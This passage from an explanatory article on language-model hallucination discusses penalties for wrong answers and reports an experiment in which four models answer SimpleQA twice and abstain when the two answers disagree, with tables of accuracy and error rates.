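Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. The net score in AA-Omniscience is the case where t is 0.5. Telling the model the penalty is new, and it lets the model adapt to the stakes. For example, a wrong guess about what an abbreviation means usually matters less than a wrong guess about an elevator's capacity.

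### Whether stated penalties work

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four models with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. These are the results without a stated penalty, with the share of wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
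|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every right one. It still lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject it. When the question included a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score.

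Stating the penalty also changed the models' behaviour when the check wasn't used. With one point off for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score per question was 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models remained overconfident. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

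This experiment changed only the prompts and the answering procedure. It shows that penalties would make a useful method look better on a leaderboard, but not that developers would then produce models that guess less. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that abstains well when a question states a penalty may still guess in ordinary use.

Kalai and colleagues did not sort the questions by how common the facts were, so the effect on rare facts is unknown. The method should work best when scarcity leaves a model guessing at random. Two random guesses at a birthday agree only once in 365 times, so the check would catch nearly all of them. Errors caused by competition are harder to catch, because the model may give the same famous wrong answer both times. If GPT-4 twice attributes Stuart Woods's *Choke* to Chuck Palahniuk, the answers agree and the check misses the error.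 A stated penalty won't prevent the error either if the model is confident in its answer.
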